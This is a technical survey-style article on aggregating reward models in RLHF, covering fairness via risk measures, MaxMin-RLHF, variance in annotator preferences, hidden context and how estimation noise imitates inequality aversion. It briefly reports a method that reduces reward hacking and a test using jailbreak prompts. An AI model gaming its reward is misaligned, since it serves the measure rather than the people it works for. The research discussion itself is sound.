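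The theorem is easy to prove because five of its seven axioms define a coherent risk measure. The important question is whether those five suit fairness, and Williamson and Menon argue for each. Without convexity, for instance, a designer could make the combined loss look smaller by dividing the population into finer groups. The axioms are sufficient, but not necessary, for a rule to be readable both as inequality aversion and as pessimism about uncertainty. The Kolm–Pollak equivalent has both readings but fails the axiom that doubling every loss should double the result, and Atkinson's fails the axiom that adding a constant to every loss should add the same constant to the result.

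The survey *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) explains that if the group is treated as a random draw, its average loss becomes a random quantity, so a risk measure can be applied even when nothing is uncertain. Williamson and Menon use CVaR in this way, with a single setting that moves the objective from the average group's loss to the worst group's. On a standard dataset for predicting income, with gender as the sensitive feature, moving the setting towards the worst group made the classifier fairer and less accurate. They also found that an earlier method for making classifiers robust, which averages only the largest losses, is a special case of theirs in which every training example is its own group.

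Designers can get fairness from a rule meant to control risk. *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (2025) measures the risk to each unit of a system, then combines those risks using a second risk measure. One version penalises any unit whose risk is above the weighted average, which keeps the units at similar levels of risk.

### Robust optimisation as fairness

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the least favourable distribution in a set, rather than for the training data itself. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) describes two uses. If the set contains slightly altered versions of the training data, the method guards against a change in conditions. If the set contains the populations that a system will serve, the method protects the population for which the system works worst.

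*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) adopts the second use and cites John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group. The paper treats accuracy as a resource that a system distributes among its users. A speech recogniser trained for low average error can do badly on a minority accent. Speakers with that accent then stop using the recogniser and supply less data, so the next version serves them even worse.

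Online services often don't know which group a user belongs to, so Hashimoto and colleagues let the adversary reweight individual examples, enough to match the data of any group above a chosen minimum size. Reducing the worst-case loss then limits the loss of the worst-served group, because the worst-case loss is at least as high. Training ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and gives extra weight to those far above it.

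In a simulation with two groups that started out equal, one group's accuracy usually fell rapidly after about 300 rounds under ordinary training, while robust training kept accuracy at about 80%. Hashimoto and colleagues also asked 1,000 online workers to retype tweets using an autocomplete system, and used their ratings to simulate which users would stay. For tweets in African-American English, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for tweets in Standard American English. The workers were assigned a dialect, so their ratings may differ from those of people who speak it.

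The method's adversary selects high losses whatever their cause, so the method gives more weight to outliers, which classical robust statistics discards. This is a problem when the outliers are bad data. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that bad data planted by an attacker can easily resemble a minority group. Verma and colleagues prove that minimising the worst-case loss can also leave calibration unequal, so that a stated 70% chance is closer to the truth for some populations than for others.

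### Raising the lowest group's reward

*MaxMin-RLHF* brings the distributive minimum to language models. Its objective is

maximise over π: min over u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where u stands for a group of people and r_u is that group's reward model. If u stood for a candidate reward model instead, this would be the pessimistic objective of training against one worst model for the whole policy.

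The method must first discover the groups. It starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Finally, it trains the policy in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest expected reward and updating the policy to raise that group's reward.

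In a small experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, four fifths of the simulated feedback favoured positive reviews and one fifth favoured short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy produced positive, short ones.

The larger experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating two groups of users who had opposing preferences. As the second group's share of the users shrank, a single reward model's accuracy on that group's choices fell from 70.4% with groups of equal size to 42%, which is worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times larger. The max-min method sorted all the simulated users into the correct groups by its fourth iteration.

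GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model, using 50 prompts. The table gives the win rates, in per cent, for the first and second group in three pairs of groups:

| Pair | Max-min | Single reward, groups equal | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| 2 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| 3 | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

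The second group did 10 to 15 points better under max-min than under a single reward model trained on ten-to-one data, and the first group did no worse. But the max-min reward models were trained on equal numbers of users from each group, so the middle column is the fairer comparison, and there the second group gained 2 to 8 points. With only 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so this is weak evidence that taking the minimum itself helped.

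### What a shared formula does not justify

Two people can use the same formula for unrelated reasons. Aaberge and colleagues point out that Atkinson's function u represents one person's preferences about their own prospects in the theory of risk, but a planner's view of how to rank incomes across people in the measurement of inequality.

The two attitudes also differ in whether evidence about the reward models can change the weights of 12% and 88%. A pessimist starts from the probability that each model is right, and tests can change that probability. If they showed that model 1 was right, option B would be worth 9 to both Ann and Bob, and there would be no reason to mark it down. In option A, the weight on Bob expresses a judgement about how much his low score matters, so no test of the models would change it.

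A designer may also drop a reward model that predicts people's choices badly, but dropping Bob because his scores differ from Ann's would defeat the purpose of an inequality-averse rule.

A technical fix that is sound for reward models can be questionable for people. Eisenstein and colleagues could reasonably pull their reward models' scores towards a common zero because the models were estimating the same quantity. Doing the same to Ann's and Bob's scores would assume that they are about equally well off on average. An inequality-averse designer can't simply assume that, because the rule is supposed to detect a lasting gap between them.

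## Does a spread of reward scores show disagreement or ignorance?

The four scores in each of options A, B and C have a variance of 9. All of that variance comes from the difference between Ann and Bob in A, and from the difference between the two reward models in B. We can see this in the full table because each score is labeled with its person and model. Preference data often lack these labels, and they also vary because people contradict themselves, which the table leaves out.

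### Three sources of variance

Suppose Ann and Bob rate some responses on several days, and a designer trains several reward models on each person's ratings from each day. The models' scores for one response can then differ for three reasons:

- Ann and Bob have different settled views of the response. Hers is 9 and his is 3.
- Neither of them is fully consistent. On any given day, each rates the response one point above or below their settled view, with equal probability.
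- Each training run adds an error of two points up or down, again with equal probability.

If the three are independent of each other, their variances add up:

total variance (14) = between people (9) + within a person (1) + estimation error (4)

The designer can separate the sources of variance by subtraction. Scores from models trained on one person's ratings from one day have a variance of 4. The variance is 5 across all of one person's days and 14 across both people, so differences between days add 1 and differences between people add 9.

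| Source | Variance | Data needed to measure it | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between people | 9 | Labels showing who made each judgement | None |
| Inconsistency within a person | 1 | Repeated judgements by the same person | Averages out |
| Estimation error | 4 | Several reward models trained on the same judgements | Shrinks, except for shared errors |

The source of the spread matters once the designer subtracts a penalty for it. Subtracting half the variance due to estimation error would take off 2 points, lowering the average score from 6 to 4. Subtracting half the total variance would take off 7 points, lowering the average to −1, mostly because Ann and Bob want different things.

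Retraining can't measure an error that every run shares, such as the preference for answers written as lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models.

The variance in option C is harder to divide between disagreement and ignorance. Ann and Bob each average 6 across the two models, and each model averages 6 across the two people. If a designer averages over the models first, the difference between Ann and Bob disappears, and the designer attributes all the variance to ignorance. A designer who looks at each model separately finds a six-point gap between them in both models and attributes all the variance to disagreement. More data would show which of them gets 9, but the gap would remain.

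### Asking the same person twice

Most preference data consist of choices between two responses, and each person usually judges a given pair only once. If the choices for one pair split 50–50, half the people may always prefer the first response and half the second. Or everyone may be unsure and might lean either way if asked again, or may find the two equally good and pick one because the form requires it.

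Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no amount of anonymous forced choices can distinguish these cases. Asking some people the same question twice reveals how much of the disagreement lasts:

(chance that two people disagree) − (chance that one person disagrees with themselves) = τ/2

To define τ, count a choice of the first response as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, and take each person's average over many repetitions. The variance of these averages across people is τ. The table shows three populations in which the choices split 50–50:

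| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half always choose the first, half always the second | 50% | 0% | 1 |
| Half choose the first 80% of the time, half 20% | 50% | 32% | 0.36 |
| Everyone chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The formula assumes that a person's second answer depends on their settled view and not on their first answer. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, the disagreement will look more lasting than it is.

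Repetition can't show whether people who choose at random are wavering or indifferent. For that, the form has to let them decline to choose.

Measuring all this for a single pair of responses takes a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated judgements and 61,000 single ones to place τ on the right side of a threshold 0.1 away with 95% confidence. Such guarantees are conservative, and in their simulations, where the differences were somewhat larger, 512 single judgements and a few dozen of each richer kind were enough. A developer could also average the gap over many pairs to show how much of the disagreement in a whole dataset is lasting.

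*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result for rewards. The estimators behind most practical learning methods can't recover the variance of a reward difference across types of user from anonymous data. Two choices from each person are enough to estimate it approximately. In the middle row of the table, a random person chooses the first response both times with probability 34%, compared with 25% if the two choices were unrelated. The difference, 0.09, is the variance of people's choice probabilities. Dividing it by the squared slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, which is 0.25² at even odds, gives a reward variance of 1.44. This is below the true value of 1.92 because the curve flattens away from even odds.

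### How often people contradict themselves

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own past queries, then repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). This rate was 73.9% when the first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight.

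Different annotators typically agree 60 to 75% of the time, according to Coste and colleagues. If both figures applied to the same task, people would disagree with themselves about as often as with each other, and almost none of the disagreement would last. But the figures come from different tasks, and ten people is a very small sample, so the comparison shows only that inconsistency could account for much of the apparent disagreement.

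Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found large inconsistencies in two existing datasets. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and a rating of 0 to a reworded version. In the harm-rating dataset, a person's ratings of two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

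This inconsistency did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half are not necessarily better judges, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A designer who removes inconsistent annotators to reduce noise may also change whose standards count.

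Annotators can disagree consistently without disagreeing about values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will answer the same way every time, so their disagreement will persist when the question is repeated, even though clearer instructions could remove it.

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) looked for evidence about why annotators disagree, using a dataset of posts that three people each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Of 950 test posts without a unanimous label, 405 split only between hateful and offensive. The annotators had also highlighted the words behind their decisions. Among pairs of annotators who labelled one of these 405 posts differently, 58.2% had more than half of their combined highlighted words in common,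 and some had highlighted exactly the same words. This makes careless reading an unlikely explanation for most of these splits. It doesn't show that the same annotators would disagree again, because nobody labelled a post twice, and Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three annotators per post are too few to separate different thresholds for calling a post hateful from noise.

Forced choices can also make people who would accept either response appear to disagree. A question about Malaysia's year of independence, for example, has two defensible answers, 1957 for Malaya and 1963 for the larger federation of Malaysia. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three Malaysian participants per prompt to accept or reject each of three responses. For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two responses.

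That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that the alternatives had real support. Still, if participants had only picked the best response, many of these cases would have been recorded as disagreement.

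### Hidden context

In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues modelled hidden context as a single variable, z, which can represent the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. A response a then has utility u(a, z). Given z, the annotator always picks the response with the higher utility, so all the randomness in the choices comes from z.

In their college-admissions case, suppose 80% of customers come from high-income families and prefer, by 1 point, an answer that leaves out the Pell Grant. The other 20% prefer, by 10 points, an answer that mentions it. Mentioning the grant is better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out.

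Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard reward-model training ranks responses by Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here means the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a response to a randomly chosen alternative. With only these two answers, leaving out the grant ranks higher. The comparisons would be the same if the poorer students preferred the mention by only 1 point, but then leaving it out would have the higher average utility. So no method that uses only such comparisons can always rank responses by their average utility.

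Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of scores. One version predicts a mean and a variance. The other, called categorical, assigns probabilities to evenly spaced scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues say the distribution represents hidden context, not uncertainty from limited data, so it may not narrow to a point even with infinite data. In the example with a total variance of 14, the distribution is meant to capture the 9 and the 1 but not the 4.

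They then scored each response by the 0.01 quantile of its distribution, the value below which only 1% of the distribution lies, and called this approach risk-averse. They tested it on a dataset where annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward models weren't given the criterion used for each comparison. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and each came with one safe and one harmful response.

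| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse categorical model scored the harmful response higher 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the standard model trained on both sets of labels. Its accuracy in picking the more helpful response to ordinary prompts was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. Without the quantile, the categorical model favored harmful responses even more often than the standard one did, so the quantile accounts for all of the safety gain. It accounts for none of the lost accuracy. These figures cover only the reward models, which Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't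 use to train a chatbot.

The hidden context here was two labelling objectives, not two populations. A helpful but harmful response scores high under one objective and low under the other, and a low quantile picks out the low scores. The rule therefore worked much like requiring a response to do acceptably on both objectives. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a designer who knew which objective each label served could train two models and combine them explicitly.

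If z had been the annotator's identity, the same procedure would have been close to maximin rather than risk aversion. Option A scores 9 for half the population and 3 for the other half, so its 0.01 quantile is 3, which is Bob's score.

A separate distribution for each response also doesn't show which person each score belongs to. Suppose a system answers two questions, and each answer is worth 9 to one person and 3 to the other. If the same person gets 9 both times, the totals are 18 and 6. If they take turns, each gets 12. In both cases, the distribution for each answer is half 9 and half 3.

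Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) raise this problem in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. They instead learn a set of complete reward functions or policies, meant to include one that suits each group. They repeatedly shuffle the recorded preferences and go through them in order, discarding the candidates that fail each one unless all the remaining candidates fail it. Different orders favour different groups, so candidates that serve a minority can survive. But their proof that each group's best policy is among the candidates worth keeping assumes noise-free data. With noisy data, a candidate could also survive by fitting mistakes.

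### Discounting a spread or representing it

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* lowers the reward for an action when annotators' ratings of it vary, on the assumption that the measured reward is less accurate in those cases. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests that included simple grid worlds. But the annotators were three simulated raters, so the tests could not reveal any harm to people whose ratings differ because their interests differ.

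The Pell Grant case shows what such harm could look like. Suppose Ann comes from a high-income family and Bob from a low-income one, and compare two answers using the mean minus half the variance:

| Answer | Ann | Bob | Mean | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the grant | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Mentions the grant | 5 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 3.5 |

The penalty selects the answer without the grant, although mentioning the grant gives a higher total and leaves the worse-off person with 5 instead of 4. Bob's large gain increases the variance, so the penalty lowers the score of the answer that helps him. A variance penalty is therefore a poor substitute for concern about Bob, even when the spread comes from differences between people.

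In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues use an ensemble of reward functions to represent different views, so they want to preserve the spread in its scores. Under their criterion, pairwise calibration, if 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, then reward functions with 70% of the ensemble's weight should rank that response higher. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the two shares.

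Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even when the shares are fully known. An approximate one can be small, because the number of reward functions needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error allowed. In practice, Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time, training each on the error that remains. A designer can then train a separate policy on each reward function, and either show users answers from several policies, let them choose a policy, or draw a policy at random according to the weights.

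Neither approach checks where the spread comes from. Halpern and colleagues assume that each annotator has a fixed ranking of responses. If everyone instead chose between two responses at random, a calibrated ensemble would still contain two opposing views, each with half the weight, although nobody holds either.

To exclude extreme views, they also show how to remove outliers without losing much calibration. Outliers are reward functions that disagree with the population far more than the best available one does. Suppose a tenth of the population has exactly the reverse of everyone else's preferences. A reward function for this minority would disagree with a random annotator 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the majority's. A badly trained reward model could have a similar disagreement rate, so removing outliers can exclude either.

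### What pooled comparisons leave open

Without annotators' identities, as Halpern and colleagues note, infinitely many mixtures of preferences can fit the same comparisons. Take three responses, X, Y and Z, and two possible populations:

| | First half ranks | Second half ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | X, Y, Z | Z, Y, X |
| Population 2 | Y, X, Z | Z, X, Y |

In both populations, every pair of responses splits 50–50, so the pooled data are identical. Each person's first choice is worth 9, their second 6 and their third 3. In population 1, Y gives everyone 6 while X and Z each leave half the people with 3, so maximin selects Y. In population 2, it selects X. An ensemble with one member for each half of population 1 is perfectly calibrated, and so is the equivalent ensemble for population 2. Taking the lowest score across a calibrated ensemble therefore doesn't reliably protect the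 worst-off person.

According to Saravanan and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that two-way comparisons cannot identify a hidden mixture of preferences in its setting, but three-way answers or rankings can.

Modelling each reward as a bell curve with its own mean r and standard deviation s leaves another gap. The probability that someone prefers response 1 is then

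Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves this probability unchanged. So does adding a constant to every mean. A variance penalty can still depend on the choice of scale:

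| Scale | X: mean, s.d. | Y: mean, s.d. | Chance X preferred | X: mean − 0.5 × variance | Y: mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 2 | 4, 1 | 81% | 4 | 3.5 |
| Doubled | 12, 4 | 8, 2 | 81% | 4 | 6 |

Both rows fit the comparisons equally well, but the penalty favours X in the first and Y in the second. A low quantile avoids this particular problem because it lies a fixed number of standard deviations below the mean. Doubling the scale therefore doubles the quantile for every response and leaves the ranking unchanged.

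Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two anchors, which are thresholds for a response's quality. Suppose the thresholds are 4 and 8, and a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 16% chance of exceeding the second. On a bell curve, 4 is then one standard deviation below the mean and 8 is one above it, so the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2. Two thresholds are enough because they give two equations for the two unknowns. The method improved reward modelling on four datasets in which people's preferences diverge.

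The anchors set the units of the scores but do not explain their variance. A standard deviation of 2 could still mean that people differ, that they are inconsistent, or that the model cannot distinguish good responses from bad ones. Fang and colleagues generated the anchor labels by applying cut-offs to scores from existing reward models or language-model judges, so the labels do not show which person a response would satisfy.

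### Two opposite mistakes

A designer who mistakes disagreement for ignorance treats people as rival hypotheses, only one of which can be right. Suppose that in each of a series of response pairs, Ann's reward model gives the first response an 80% chance of being chosen and Bob's gives it 20%. If 60% of people are like Ann and 40% are like Bob, the first response will be chosen 56% of the time.

Now suppose the designer starts with even odds on the two models and updates them after 100 choices, of which 56 favour the first response. Each of those 56 choices multiplies the odds on Ann's model by four, and each of the other 44 divides them by four. The final odds are 4¹², or about 17 million to one, in favour of Ann's model. An average weighted by these odds gives Bob's model almost no weight, although 40% of the population is like him. The designer's mistake was to assume that everyone shared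 one set of preferences. With annotators' identities and enough choices from each, the designer could have estimated the 60–40 split instead.

The opposite mistake gives a faulty model the veto that a person should have. Suppose five reward models, all trained to predict the same population's average rating, score a response 8, 8, 8, 8 and 1. All five score the alternative 5, so the lowest-score rule selects the alternative. If the 1 is an error and the response is worth 8 to everyone, everyone loses 3 points. If the five scores instead belong to five people, the same choice raises the worst-off person's score from 1 to 5.

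A pessimist would want to test the fifth model, but someone who treats it as a stakeholder would see no reason to. Methods that identify groups from the data, such as *MaxMin-RLHF*, could lead to the same mistake if they group careless annotators together and then prioritize that group's score.

Comparisons alone can't justify a veto, even one that belongs to a real person. Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of different people's rewards ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits their choices. The minimum can rank them differently, because adding a constant to Bob's scores but not Ann's fits the same choices and can change who counts as worse off. The designer can give Bob extra weight in the average if the weights are fixed in advance. Giving priority to whoever is worse off requires separate evidence about how well off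 each person is. Anchors could supply that evidence, but only if the thresholds mean the same thing to Ann and Bob.

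## How does noise in reward estimates imitate inequality aversion?

Anchors can make a score of 6 mean the same thing for Ann and Bob, but the scores will still contain errors. Under a concave function, these errors lower the average value by an amount called the Jensen gap, just as inequality between people would.

Suppose a response is truly worth 6 to both Ann and Bob. The reward model has learned from many people like Ann and few like Bob. Its errors average zero for both, but have a standard deviation of 0.5 for Ann and 2 for Bob.

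### From noise to a lower score

We write a noisy score as r + ε, where r is the true value and ε is an error with mean zero and variance σ², and call the concave function φ. We derive the penalty for noise, in points, in four steps.

1. Close to r, φ(r + ε) ≈ φ(r) + φ′(r)ε + ½φ″(r)ε². Here φ′ is the slope of the function and φ″ is the rate at which the slope changes, which is negative for a function that bends downwards.
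2. Averaging over the errors removes the middle term and turns ε² into σ², so E[φ(r + ε)] ≈ φ(r) + ½φ″(r)σ².
3. An exact score of r − d has the value φ(r − d) ≈ φ(r) − φ′(r)d.
4. Setting the two values equal gives d ≈ ½σ² × (−φ″(r)/φ′(r)).

The fraction −φ″/φ′ measures how sharply the function bends relative to its slope, and economists call it the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. For φ(u) = −exp(−αu), the function behind the Kolm–Pollak equivalent, the coefficient is α everywhere. If the errors are also Gaussian, the fall is exactly ασ²/2, which is the pessimist's variance penalty with α in place of 1/β.

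With α at 0.5, the errors affect Ann and Bob very differently:

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 6 | 6 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.5 | 2 |
| Fall, ασ²/2 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Equivalent score | 5.94 | 5.00 |
| Factor on the marginal weight, exp(α²σ²/2) | 1.03 | 1.65 |

Noise in the reward estimates makes two equally well-off people appear almost a point apart. Their Kolm–Pollak equivalent is about 5.41 instead of 6. A real gap, with Ann at 7.6 and Bob at 4.4, would lower it by the same amount.

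The fall also depends on how lopsided and heavy-tailed the errors are, through further terms of the expansion that Hahami and colleagues write out. Suppose the model underrates Bob by 6 points a tenth of the time and overrates him by two thirds of a point otherwise. The variance is still 4, but the fall is 1.95 instead of 1.00. If the errors are reversed, so that the rare large ones are overestimates, the fall is only 0.46.

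### A lower score but a higher weight

The last row of the table shows an effect in the other direction. The slope φ′ is the weight on a small benefit to a person. For the exponential function, noise multiplies the average slope by the mean of exp(−αε), which is exp(α²σ²/2) for Gaussian errors. A small, certain benefit to Bob therefore counts about 1.6 times as much as the same benefit to Ann, even though he is no worse off than she is.

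This happens whenever the slope falls quickly at first and then more slowly, as it does for exponential and power functions. Economists call this property prudence, and it explains why people save more when their future income is uncertain.

The two effects lead to different decisions. If the system can raise either person's score by a guaranteed 0.1, it will choose Bob. But suppose two responses are equally good for Ann, and one is worth 6 to Bob with an error of 2, while the other is worth 5.2 with almost no error. The system chooses the second response because it values the first at only 5, and Bob loses 0.8 on average.

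The system would thus give people with highly uncertain reward estimates priority for small, certain improvements. It would also often fail to choose the responses that are best for them.

### The lowest of several noisy scores

The minimum is also a concave function of the scores, but it has a kink instead of a smooth bend, so the formula with φ″ doesn't apply. Suppose several groups all have a true score of 6 and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate then falls below 6 by the following amounts on average:

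| Number of groups | Average shortfall of the lowest estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The group with the lowest estimated reward tends to be one that the reward model has underrated, which is the optimizer's curse in reverse. Doubling the errors doubles the amount by which that group's estimate falls short of its true reward. This shortfall nearly disappears if one group is truly far below the rest, because the lowest estimate then almost always belongs to that group.

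When the errors differ in size, the noisiest group has the lowest estimate too often. Suppose four groups have the same true reward, and the standard error is 0.5 for three of them and 2 for the fourth. The fourth group then has the lowest estimate about 42% of the time instead of 25%. It also has the highest estimate about 42% of the time, but a maximin rule uses only the lowest estimate.

### A bias or a deliberate evaluation

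The same fall in value can be mistaken or intended. It is a mistake if a designer plugs noisy estimates into φ as if they were true, because the errors then count as inequality. A designer may instead average φ over a posterior, a probability distribution for Bob's true well-being given the data. The designer then lowers Bob's score intentionally, because he may be badly off.

Suppose that in a larger population, people's true scores average 6 with a variance of 4, and each estimate has an error variance of 4. If the scores and errors are both Gaussian and α is still 0.5, the Kolm–Pollak equivalent is the average minus a quarter of the variance.

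| Scores that enter the formula | Variance across people | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| True scores | 4 | 5.0 |
| Raw estimates | 8 | 4.0 |
| Posterior means | 2 | 5.5 |
| Whole posteriors | 2, plus 2 within each posterior | 5.0 |

The posterior mean is the Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse. Here it moves every estimate halfway towards the average of 6, cutting the variance from 8 to 2. Raw estimates overstate inequality, while these shrunken ones understate it. Averaging φ over each person's whole posterior gives the right answer because the remaining uncertainty about each person makes up for the spread missing from the shrunken estimates.

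A designer can also reach 5.0 by adjusting the scores. A designer using raw estimates must add ασ²/2, or 1 point, to each score to cancel the effect of the errors, while one using posterior means must subtract half a point from each because each posterior has a variance of 2. Subtracting a pessimism penalty from raw scores therefore moves them in the wrong direction for measuring inequality.

Shrinkage makes it harder to identify the worst off. If Bob's raw score is 2, his posterior mean is 4. That is the best single guess about him, but if he really is at 2, it understates his distance from the average by half.

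*Shrink Responsibly* (2026), a guide to these methods for economists, shows the same pattern in estimates of how much individual schools contribute to pupils' results. For elementary schools, shrinking reduced the mean squared error by 24%. But the standard deviation of the shrunken estimates, 0.097, understates how much schools differ, while that of the raw estimates overstates it. The guide recommends reporting a separate estimate of the true spread.

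Another option, called constrained Bayes, is to stretch the shrunken estimates until their variance matches the true variance. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) traces the method to work by Louis in 1984. Constrained Bayes would put Bob at about 3.2. The stretched estimates describe the whole population better, but are less accurate for each person.

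A small ensemble creates a bias in the opposite direction. Hahami and colleagues note that their pessimistic score is too high on average when they compute it from only a few models, because a small sample misses part of the spread. To a first approximation, five models give only four fifths of the intended penalty.

### Correcting measures of inequality

Engineers who check whether a classifier works equally well for different groups face the same bias. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022), three researchers at Twitter examined six measures of the differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst group. All six overstated the true differences. For the variance, the excess has a simple form:

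expected variance of the estimates = true variance + average error variance

In one simulation, a classifier is right 80% of the time for each of 100 groups, and a tester checks 50 cases per group. Chance alone gives the measured accuracies a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured accuracies removes the upward bias caused by this noise.

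Confidence intervals need a second correction. The usual method, bootstrapping, draws new samples from data that already contain errors, which adds the noise again. In 1,000 simulations with equal groups, the 95% intervals never included the true value of zero with one correction or none. With both corrections, 99.7% of the intervals included it.

Lum and colleagues then trained a classifier on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of high earners it correctly identified seemed to differ clearly by race and by age. After the corrections, the researchers could no longer rule out that the share was the same across groups. Some of the groups were very small, so this doesn't show that the classifier treated them equally.

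Economists worked on this problem earlier because surveys measure income badly. Chesher and Schluter (2002), in *Welfare Measurement and Measurement Error*, derived approximate formulas for how these errors distort a range of inequality and poverty measures. The distortion depends on the variance of the errors and on features of the observed incomes, but not on the shape of the error distribution. Researchers who have an estimate of the error variance can therefore correct the measures, and those who don't can try several values to see how much the results change. Chesher and Schluter illustrated this with Indonesian household spending data.

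These corrections can fail when the errors are related to the true values. *The Consequences of Non-Classical Measurement Error for Distributional Analysis* (2004) models the incomes of white couples in the United States in the early 1990s, with an error variance one third of the true variance of log income. It counts a couple as poor if their income is below half the median. The last column of the table gives Atkinson's index, with γ = 2, for the same distributions.

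| Error in log income | Measured poverty rate | Atkinson's index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 21% |
| Independent of true income | 11% | 27% |
| Correlation of −0.3 with true income | 8% | 21% |
| Correlation of −0.69 with true income | 3% | 12% |

A negative correlation means that surveys tend to overstate low incomes and understate high ones, which narrows the measured spread. With a correlation of −0.3, this narrowing almost exactly cancels the spread that the errors add, so subtracting the error variance would make the estimate worse. *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025) compares survey answers with administrative records and finds a negative correlation between income and the error in euros.

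Reward models may well err in this way too. Training on little data tends to pull predictions towards what is typical, so a model could overrate responses for people they serve unusually badly. The noise would then hide inequality. You can't tell from the scores alone whether this is happening. The German researchers could tell because they had a second, more reliable measurement of the same people's incomes.

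### A concave function without priority for anyone

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) apply a concave function to reward scores to make the policy produce "good" responses more often, a goal unrelated to inequality. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response.

With the usual KL penalty, they can achieve this by using the logarithm of the probability that a response is good as its reward. The trained policy then behaves like the starting model restricted to good responses. The Bradley–Terry model supplies this probability, which gives the transformed reward

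u = −log(1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

where r_ref is the score of the reference. The function is almost a straight line far below the reference and almost flat far above it. Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Raw scores would make the policy about ten times as likely to choose the second, relative to where it started. The transformed scores raise its relative chance by only about 1%.

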